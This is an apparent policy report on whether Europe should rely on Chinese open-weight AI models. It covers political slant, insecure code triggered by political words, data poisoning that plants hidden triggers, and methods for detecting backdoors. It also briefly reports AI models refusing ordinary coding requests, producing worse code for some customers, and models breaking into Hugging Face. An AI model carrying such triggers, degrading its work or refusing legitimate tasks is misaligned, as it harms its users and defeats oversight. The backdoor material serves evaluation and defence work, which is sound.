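According to *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* warns that every question people ask DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI. Both concerns are about DeepSeek's own service, not downloaded copies of its models.

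The software around a model's weights can open a network connection, though the weights can't do so by themselves. Some models come with extra code that runs when a user loads them, and some older file formats can carry hidden code with the weights. A careful laboratory reads the extra code, which is usually short, and uses a file format that can hold only numbers.

Agents need more checking because they have tools that reach the outside world. If a company asks an agent to research a customer, the agent may type the customer's name into a search engine. A model with a hidden trigger could in principle also put confidential text into a web address that an attacker controls. Testers can give the agent a simulated internet on an isolated computer, record every address it tries to reach, and plant a fake password in its files to see whether the password appears in a request. Even if it never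 does, the company should limit what the agent can reach in daily use, since the test may not have included the situation that triggers a leak. Ofonagoro also writes that local deployment still requires access controls and oversight.

European hosting companies usually defend their use of Chinese models by saying that the data stay in Europe. Mendès France accepts this but objects that hosting the models in Europe does not remove their political slant.

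### Political answers

The obvious way to test for political slant is to ask about topics on which the Chinese government has a fixed position and compare the answers with that position. CAISI did this in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, scoring each answer by the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points it agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese-language average was about as high as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

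A score of 26 percent could come from a few answers that followed the party line closely or from many that followed it a little, so it does not mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda.

*Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, interpreted models' answers instead of scoring them. It covered models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese official messaging. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking gave propaganda-style answers on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. This result can be consistent with CAISI's low score for English, because an average over many questions can be low even when the answers on a few topics are very slanted.

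Reading the answers also reveals propaganda that a count of refusals would miss. Colville and colleagues distinguish "hard propaganda", short answers full of official slogans, from "soft propaganda", which looks like any other chatbot answer but plays down criticism or leaves out facts. When they asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure and described the government's swift response. However, another reader might judge the same answers differently, and this approach doesn't show how often a model behaves this way.

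The slant can also affect questions that have nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports an experiment in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from national cuisine to human rights. The table shows the percentage of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China, often in official language, largely replaced the answer about the other country.

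| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14 | About 14 |

The topic of a question affected the answers much more than the country it was about. Questions about food and geography got normal answers, except when they were about Taiwan. Even a question about Taiwan's national cuisine could produce a statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

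CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used Anthropic's Claude to score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. The figures therefore describe what an OpenRouter user would see, and the downloaded weights might do better or worse. The JRC could check this fairly easily because it runs the models itself.

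In an example closer to European security, the Estonian intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, and about 80 percent of the answer consisted of China's official talking points. When the service asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, DeepSeek said it could not answer. The service does not say how many questions it asked or which version of DeepSeek it used, so this is evidence that such answers occur, but not of how often. To learn how a Chinese model would serve European officials, the JRC would have to ask about Estonia and Ukraine as well as Tiananmen.

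### Models made in Europe

A model's country of origin does not reliably predict its political answers. In late October 2026, Mendès France questioned models offered by European organisations in French, English and Chinese on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, and collected 4,409 answers.

Mistral Medium, developed in France, rejected or denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in 0 of 10 in French and English. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral's newer Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law.

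GLM, which Mistral also offers, responded with propaganda or refusals in 64 percent of cases in Chinese and 47 percent in English. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, hosted by the French company OVHcloud, did so in 77 percent of cases in English and 44 percent in French.

CEIAS found only about 14 percent for Qwen 3.5, but its table covers questions about other countries, while Mendès France asked about subjects that are sensitive for Beijing. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan itself, Qwen's failure rate was 97.5 percent. A laboratory could honestly describe the same model as slightly or extremely biased, depending on the questions it chose.

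The Portuguese government's model, Amália, may show how a European model can pick up Chinese positions. Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings. EuroLLM, the European model on which Amália was built, gave that answer in none of its 36 responses. The behaviour must therefore have appeared during later training. The developers used DeepSeek to generate some of the safety data for that training and an Alibaba tool to filter it. That data is the most likely cause, though other parts of the later training could also have contributed. Mendès France does not establish where Mistral Medium's answers came from.

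### Why the language of the question matters

Language models learn from human writing, which describes the same events differently in different languages. *The Language You Ask In* (2026) gives the example of the war in Ukraine, which Russian, Ukrainian and Western media cover in fundamentally different ways. A question in Russian may make a model more likely to use phrases from Russian news.

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, published in January 2026 by Policy Genome, a non-profit he founded, Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to CEPA, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. The training text is a more likely cause than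 a deliberate choice by the developer, because a Chinese company has little apparent reason to train a model to repeat Russian propaganda only in Russian.

Chinese-language text is skewed in a similar way, because censors in China remove most writing about the Xinjiang camps and leave the official denials. Models therefore train on many more denials in Chinese than in English. This could explain part of Mistral Medium's result, even if Mistral didn't intend it. It can't explain all of it, because American developers also train on Chinese text and their models' answers hardly ever denied the camps.

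China's rules may also cause Chinese models to behave differently in different languages. According to CEIAS, a developer seeking approval for a public AI service must submit a test set of 2,000 questions. The model must handle at least 90 percent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within official limits, and wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of the harmless ones. Developers presumably train their models for this test mainly in Chinese, and the effects may carry over only partly to other languages.

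Some findings don't fit the pattern. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given over 100 prompts, responded with almost the same refusals and official positions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. This may be because they were finished chatbots, whose developers can add filters that work in every language.

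Testers therefore cannot safely assume that a model tested in English will behave the same way, or better, in Polish. The EU has 24 official languages, so asking 100 questions five times in each would produce 12,000 answers per model. A laboratory with its own server could manage that, but someone would still have to check the translations and scores in all 24 languages.

### The same model in different surroundings

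Testing a model in isolation makes the test easier to repeat, but the results can misrepresent the finished product. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions without internet access and on Moonshot's international website, where it could search. The online version gave balanced answers on some topics where the offline version had repeated government positions, and it cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On other topics, it began an answer based on international sources and then replaced it with a refusal, probably because of a filter on Moonshot's servers.

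The online version also repeatedly recommended a study tour of southern Xinjiang with links to Chinese government messaging when the researchers asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The offline version recommended nothing, so the offline test would have missed this behaviour.

Small changes to a model or a question can also affect the answers. A Malaysian company built its chatbot NurAI on DeepSeek's V3. Asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues also mention retrained models that became more censored again after compression. A laboratory that rounds a model's weights to fit its server therefore has another reason to check some answers against the original model.

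### Political words and insecure code

For a European software company, the security of the code a model writes probably matters more than the model's answers about Tibet. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that the two can be connected. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, tested the downloadable weights of DeepSeek's R1, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have influenced the results.

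CrowdStrike prepared 50 coding tasks, such as working with a database or encrypting data. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code. Another language model then rated each answer for vulnerabilities.

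R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt contained no political or other description, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points.

Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large between two samples of 250 would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence, because with 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be likely even if the descriptions had no effect.

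The pattern across descriptions is more convincing, because mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet were among those that made the code significantly less secure. The rating model is another source of error, since it identified vulnerable code correctly in only 91 percent of the 85 answers a person checked. Its mistakes would explain the difference only if it rated code for Tibetan or Uyghur customers more harshly.

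CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning, which often contained a detailed plan for the task before the model broke off and refused with an apology. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from training.

R1 dates from January 2025, and these results may not hold for V4.1-Flash. ENISA or the JRC could repeat the experiment to check. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 19 and 27 percent, they would need about 400 answers to prompts with a political description and 400 to prompts without one.

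### How a hidden trigger can get into a model

A developer can deliberately train a trigger into a model, but someone else can also add one through the training data, which is called data poisoning. The attacker creates examples that pair a chosen word with a chosen behaviour, and the model learns the connection. The examples might be on web pages that a developer collects, or in a data set that a European company uses for fine-tuning.

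In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding a lot of clean data to poisoned training data can make the poison more effective. They told Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users mixed in. This time the model gave German answers to 72 percent of the test questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

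They explain this with a simple statistical model, which in outline looks like this:

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

In every poisoned example, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) appear together, so both equal 1. If a is the weight on the task and b the weight on the trigger, these examples establish only that a + b = 1, and training tends to link the German to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task, so the German doesn't appear there. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the German, so adding them forces a to be 0 and b to be 1, and the model learns to respond to the name.

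Someone who checks a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Reading the data wouldn't help either, since the poisoned lists look like any other lists of numbers.

The German experiment depends on both copies starting from the same model, but Clarke and colleagues got similar results without this condition. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with outdated American bird names. After they added 20,000 examples with modern names, the model answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century 72 percent of the time. The effect was smaller in a test with harmful behaviour, where adding clean data raised the share of harmful or hostile answers from about 7 to 16 percent when the trigger was present.

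These experiments used small models, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves. Their choice of a Qwen model is not evidence against Alibaba. The experiments suggest that if ENISA found a harmful trigger in a Chinese model, it would still need further evidence to conclude that the developer had put it there.

### Is there evidence of deliberate sabotage?

None of the studies of released Chinese models described above shows that a developer deliberately planted a harmful trigger. CrowdStrike's study comes closest, but the company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour elsewhere. If R1 had learned to associate the Uyghurs with something bad, it might do worse work in general when they were mentioned.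 CrowdStrike didn't have enough information to determine the cause.

FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, goes further and suggests in its title that the effect is intentional. The size of the effect counts somewhat against this, because a saboteur would normally want a more dependable result than a rise from 19 to 27 percent. A saboteur who wanted to avoid suspicion might still settle for it.

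In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning about the limits of testing is reasonable, but it is not an example of sabotage. The committees' report has a classified annex, so American officials may know more than they have published.

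The evidence that developers deliberately shape political answers is much stronger, because Chinese rules openly require it. A model that repeats the government's position on Taiwan complies with those rules, and this doesn't make it more likely that its developer has hidden a trigger to harm customers.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 3,000 randomly chosen coding tasks and finds no sabotage. It can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, but it can work out how high the rate could be. If the model fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it passes all n tasks is

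(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails a proportion p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A laboratory that sees no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tasks the limit is 0.1 percent, or one failure in 1,000. For ten tests the exact limit is 26 percent, so Mendès France's result of 0 denials out of 10 for Mistral Medium in French and English does not rule out occasional denials.

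The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. The model could fail every time someone typed a certain trigger and still pass the whole test, because the trigger might never appear in it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words, each chosen from 10,000 common ones, which gives a trillion possible sequences. If each of the 3,000 tasks is 100 words long, together they contain about 294,000 three-word sequences. Even if the words were random, the chance that the trigger was among them would be about one in 3.4 million.

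Tests can also miss a trigger that people occasionally use. If one coding request in 10,000 mentioned Tibet, the effect CrowdStrike measured would raise R1's overall share of vulnerable code from 19 percent to 19.0008 percent, a change too small for any general benchmark to detect. CrowdStrike found the effect because it had guessed which words to try.

A trigger can be a word, a date, such as any day after the start of 2028, or the name of a particular company in the files an agent is reading. On an isolated computer, testers can set the clock forward and invent company files, but only if they think to test for those triggers.

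### What testers can do with the weights

Having the weights makes it easier to find hidden triggers by guessing. A laboratory can send a model millions of pairs of requests that differ in a single detail, such as the customer's country, and compare the answers. The developer can't limit the number of requests or see which words the laboratory is trying. Such tests would probably find triggers connected with obvious subjects, such as Taiwan or European defence companies, but not one as hard to guess as a password.

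Testers can also write the beginning of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Colville and colleagues began a small Qwen3 model's reasoning with a statement that it needed to remember what its fine-tuning had taught it about China. The model then listed rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. The list doesn't directly show how the model was trained, because the opening already implied that such rules existed. One rule was to answer in English, which looks more like something inferred from the question than something Alibaba had trained the model to do. But when the researchers used the same method for the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the model's rules were to be neutral and objective, according to CEIAS. That comparison is better evidence of special treatment for China than the list itself.

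Another approach is to choose a harmful output and search for inputs that produce it. A tester who has the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search automatically for text that makes the model, for example, leave a password check out of a program. The tester has to know which harmful output to look for. The search may also find odd strings of characters that confuse the model but that nobody planted, and failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there is none.

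Examining a model's internal calculations helps most once a tester has an example of the hidden behaviour, because without one it is hard to know where to look. If mentioning Tibet makes the model write worse code, for instance, the tester can compare the calculations with and without the word, find where they differ, and try to suppress the difference.

If the weights of an earlier version are available, testers can ask both versions the same questions. Mendès France's comparison of Amália with EuroLLM did this and narrowed the cause to one stage of training. Few Chinese developers publish every intermediate version, but comparing even two successive releases could help testers date a change.

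Finding a slant is also easier than removing it. Abliteration removes refusals, but Colville and colleagues found that abliterated versions of DeepSeek still steered their answers towards official positions, and that none of the retrained models they tested had lost the slant entirely. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* likewise reports that retrained versions of DeepSeek could still give problematic answers on subjects such as Taiwan. The Swiss company Infomaniak instead adds instructions, filters and checks against sources such as Wikipedia to Qwen. Its assistant answered correctly in a few tests by Mendès France, which is encouraging, but there were too few tests to draw a conclusion.

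Software companies can protect themselves from insecure code more simply, by checking the code itself. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time even when the request contained no political words. A company that has a person or a separate tool review everything a model writes will catch many of those flaws. It will also catch some of the flaws a trigger might add, even if it doesn't know what the trigger is.

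## Should Europe rely on Chinese open-weight models?

The tests became public in the same week as a report that a large German technology firm had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. Stanciuc doesn't name the firm, but it was almost certainly Ecosia, a search engine in Berlin. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Ecosia now gets several open-weight models, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, through a German platform called Melious.

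Supporters of this kind of switch cite lower costs and protection against another American cut-off. Critics worry about hidden triggers and about swapping one foreign dependence for another. Many of them want Europe to use and build its own models instead.

### How many Europeans use Chinese models?

Ecosia had moved from OpenAI to Mistral only in May 2026, explaining in *Our AI just got even better* that it wanted independent European technology "not subject to political whims". Less than five months later, its founder and chief executive, Christian Kroll, told Politico that replacing Mistral had roughly halved costs and improved quality. He complained of overloaded servers and said that Mistral was a year behind its competitors, according to 송 (2026), in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*. Politico published no bills or test results that readers could use to check these claims.

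The comparison may also have been unfair to Mistral. Ecosia used Mistral Small 3.2 to summarise search results, and 송 reports that its chatbot used Mistral Small 4. Neither was Mistral's best model. Melious offers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were among the world's best open-weight models, so Kroll may have been comparing small French models with large Chinese ones.

Melious runs its models on servers in eight EU countries and says data does not leave Europe. Other European companies sell similar services. The German platform nuwacom added Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in August, according to its press release, *nuwacom integriert führende Open Weight-Modelle als günstigere, EU-souveräne CoPilot-Alternative* (2026). Mistral and OVHcloud also offer Chinese models.

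The best figures on actual use come from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees by telephone in the summer of 2026. IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026) gives the share of AI-using companies that used each application:

| Application | Share of companies (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 35 |
| Google Gemini | 28 |
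| Meta Llama | 8 |
| SAP's AI functions | 6 |
| Claude | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |
| Alibaba Qwen | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 |

Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) states in its headline that Chinese AI is practically irrelevant to German business. But in December, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that one in five start-ups uses AI models from China.

Both findings can be true, because start-ups are a small part of the economy and use AI much more intensively. More than a third of those in the December survey train their own models, and start-ups that do so are likely to consider starting from open weights. The summer survey probably missed some use of Chinese models, because it asked which "applications" a company uses, and an employee who uses a German chatbot may not know that it runs on Qwen. Neither survey covers governments or the other 26 member states.

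Worldwide figures suggest that Chinese models are popular with developers, but they are weak evidence of use in Europe. Chinese releases have the largest share of generative model downloads on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026). The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people and another may never be run.

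### How good is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October and said it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). The model has a trillion weights and uses 52 billion of them at each step. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centre.

Independent results fit the claim. The preview version of Large 4 scored 38.4 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and ranked eighth among open models, 송 reports. All seven models ahead of it were Chinese, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46.3. The table compares Large 4 with three of the others, including the cost of running each model on the index's tasks.

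| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 44.8 | About $2 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.6 | About $2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 39.5 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38.4 | $1.13 |

Large 4 was cheaper than the best Chinese models, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than Large 4 and cost about a quarter as much. A company running a million such tasks a year would pay $1.13 million for Large 4 and $270,000 for V4.1-Flash.

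The firm Surge AI compared five models' coding in a blind test, and Large 4 came second, behind Claude Opus 5 and slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Mistral published that result and presumably wouldn't have if its model had come last. Still, a model that is weaker overall can be better at the job a company needs it for, so a software company has reason to run its own comparison.

Large 4 is a big improvement on Mistral's previous large model, which scored only 9 on the same index. But these rankings are from October, and Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

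### The case for using Chinese models

Cost is the most common argument for relying on Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June because of what it paid for AI models. Harvey was then spending $1.50 to provide a service it sold for $1. Its margin turned positive after it built its own model on Kimi K3. Harvey may have changed its prices or cut other costs too, so the new model may not explain the whole improvement.

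Kroll also argues more broadly that Europe missed the first phase of the AI boom, but that European companies can now compete by building on open models without spending billions on training their own. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has likewise argued that Europe will gain more from using frontier AI than from building it, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Her argument isn't an endorsement of Chinese models, since companies could use American ones instead.

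The third argument is that Chinese open-weight models protect European users from American decisions to cut off access. In June, an American order cut European customers off from two Anthropic models overnight. A company with its own copy of a Chinese model could have kept using it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that customers should own their technology so that nobody can turn it off "from one day to another". Mensch was promoting Mistral's models, but a downloaded Chinese model has the same advantage.

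### The case against

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, wrote *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* in response to an article in The Economist that recommended opening up to models such as DeepSeek. He accepts that Chinese models would insure Europe against an American lockout, but argues that Europe would face similar risks if the conflict over Taiwan escalated.

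His main worry is that a model could contain a hidden trigger, so that it works normally for years and changes its behaviour only in a particular situation, such as a crisis over Taiwan. He writes that safety training does not reliably remove such triggers, and he considers them a serious risk for companies that use a model to control critical infrastructure or production.

Nobody has published an example of such a trigger in a released Chinese model, but tests can't rule one out, so it makes sense to consider how much damage a trigger could do. It could do little in a model that drafts marketing emails, but a lot in one that can open valves at a waterworks. The waterworks could use a Chinese model to summarise maintenance reports and give no model, Chinese or otherwise, control of the valves.

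Küsters also objects to the models' political slant, and thinks European alternatives such as Mistral's are good enough for most industrial uses. He points out that a smaller model trained for a specific task often beats a general frontier model. Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, similarly argues in IT Finanzmagazin that many jobs don't need the largest and newest model, and that this gives European developers an opportunity. One candidate is Kolibri, from the German company Aleph Alpha. It has a permissive licence and runs on a single chip, while Large 4 needs several, according to *Open-Source-KI selbst hosten* (Aleinikov, 2026).

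This argument works well for narrow tasks but is weaker for coding agents and cyber defence, where general ability matters more and the best Chinese models score higher than Mistral's on most published tests.

### The case for building European models

Mensch wants Europe to keep building its own frontier models. In his October essay "Build or surrender", he wrote that leaving them to the United States and China would be a fundamental mistake. He compared this to the internet, where Europe now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, also wants European models, so that more of the money made from AI stays in Europe. Both men run companies that would benefit if Europe kept building its own models.

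Mensch says that apps built on American or Chinese models would give Europe a "big trade balance problem". This is convincing for closed American models, because European customers pay the developer for every request. It is much less convincing for Chinese open-weight models. When Ecosia uses GLM through Melious, it pays a German company for computing, and Z.ai may get nothing. Some money still leaves Europe to pay for Nvidia's chips, but that also happens when a customer uses Mistral.

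He also argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. That is a reason to prefer open weights from any country.

Mistral isn't fully independent either. According to Fortune, it relies partly on American chips and cloud computing. Its investors include Nvidia and South Korea's Samsung, and Kroll said that dependence on foreign investors was not true sovereignty. Such dependence is an odd reason to switch to Chinese models, whose developers aren't European either. It makes sense only if owning or freely choosing a copy of a model matters more than who made it, and Mistral also publishes weights.

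IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026) reports that in another Bitkom survey, 96 percent of German companies said they would prefer AI applications from German providers, but 64 percent would not accept any drawbacks to get them. Governments could support European developers by buying from them even when a foreign model is cheaper. They may not do so, however. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reports that Germany has pulled out of a project with Mistral and SAP.

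### OpenAI's warning

On 14 October, a week after Lepassaar's interview, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in Dublin that businesses using cheap Chinese models were taking a cybersecurity risk. She recommended "more Western models on the cyber front". Constantin does not report her citing any test result or incident as evidence.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter, since every company that moves to a free Chinese model is a potential lost customer. Friar put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of close to $50 billion. The company's own security record is also poor. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July and had reached four Australian government agencies by September.

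The Hugging Face case counts somewhat against her advice. When the company investigated the break-in, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face instead used its own copy of GLM-5.2, which helped it check over 17,000 actions and stop the intrusion. A Western model with less strict safeguards might have worked just as well, but the defenders needed one they could use immediately.

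Friar could still be right about some products. CAISI found that American closed models resisted hijacking for longer than GLM-5.2 did, but this finding covers particular models, not all Chinese ones.

Anthropic's head of international said at the same event that open models carry more risk by definition. This argument is mostly about misuse, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and it applies to Mistral's models too. A European company doesn't reduce this risk by avoiding Chinese models, since criminals can download them anyway.

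### What the US House committees found

American politicians are having a similar argument. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry also examined whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

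The House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. The committees also say that much of the Chinese progress comes from using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

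The committees see the releases as a strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy also wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is fairly strong evidence that parts of the Chinese state want this dependence, but it doesn't show that every developer publishes weights for that reason or that the strategy will work.

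The committees compare the models to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The comparison is useful because a model can end up inside other products under another name, and finding every copy may be harder than finding an antenna. But it is misleading in other ways, because replacing a model doesn't require work on masts, and a model on an isolated server can keep running without its maker.

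The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows how dangerous freely available models can be, but the banks could not have protected themselves by avoiding Chinese AI.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including supporting American open-weight models and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. The recommendations are not yet binding. If Congress adopted the restriction on federal contracts, though, a European company that sells software to an American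 agency might have to prove that the software contains no Chinese model.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration is considering a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A similar rule in Europe would help with the problem in Bitkom's survey that companies may not know what is inside the software they buy.

Chinese commentators explain the trend differently. *Chinesische große Sprachmodelle erobern internationale Unternehmen* (王, 2026), published on a Chinese state website, quotes analysts who credit lower costs, better performance and customers' wish to diversify their suppliers. DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi for simpler work and Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But the article appeared in July, so it isn't a reply to the House report, and its analysts are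 not speaking for the government.

### Do downloaded weights create dependence?

A European company with its own copy of a Chinese model can keep running it without China, but can still come to depend on China for the next model. The table shows what would probably happen under two kinds of restriction.

| What the company uses | The US orders AI developers to cut off foreign customers | China stops new open releases |
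|---|---|---|
| American closed model | Stops working | No effect |
| Chinese developer's online service | No direct effect | Depends on the order |
| Chinese weights on European servers | Keep working | Keep working, with no new versions |
| Mistral weights on European servers | Keep working | No effect |

All four also depend on American chips. If the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's chips to Europe, existing servers would keep working, but companies would struggle to add more.

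A lack of new versions matters more for some jobs than for others. An old model can sort customer emails just as well next year, but it becomes less useful for finding security flaws as attackers move to better models. Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, and ten months later its successor scored about four times as high as Large 3 on the Artificial Analysis index. A company stuck with a model as old as Large 3 would be at a serious disadvantage in any work where competitors had the newer one.

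Beijing might restrict releases. The committees mention reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, though the approval system proposed in October would automatically approve open-source releases. Developers can also change their own terms. The House Homeland Security Committee says some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Alibaba kept its newest flagship model closed.

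Support is less of a problem because companies such as Melious can run the models and help customers without the developers' involvement. If testers found a security weakness, European engineers could fine-tune the model or put a filter around it, though they would not have the original training data.

The work of switching models can also make a company dependent on the one it has. If a company has 200 automated tasks and needs two hours to retest each one, changing models would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Leaving an American model would take much the same work, but a company with a downloaded copy can at least choose when to do it. Ecosia changed its provider twice in five months, so the work seems manageable for a search engine's summaries and chatbot.

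The ability to train large models would be the hardest thing for Europe to replace. If European companies only adapt Chinese models, few people in Europe will learn to build one from scratch, and Europe could not quickly catch up if the releases stopped. This is a good reason to keep some European developers in business even while other companies use Chinese weights.

### What supplier rules would mean for local models

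European restrictions on Chinese AI have so far focused on data. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In July 2025, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration after a warning from the country's cybersecurity agency. The warning excluded open-source models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

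The EU's rules on high-risk suppliers began with mobile networks. In 2020 the EU agreed on recommended measures for 5G, and many member states used them to restrict Huawei and ZTE. The Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act would make parts of this approach binding and extend it to other critical sectors, such as energy and health. The EU could then restrict technology from suppliers controlled by a country it considers a cybersecurity concern. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree.

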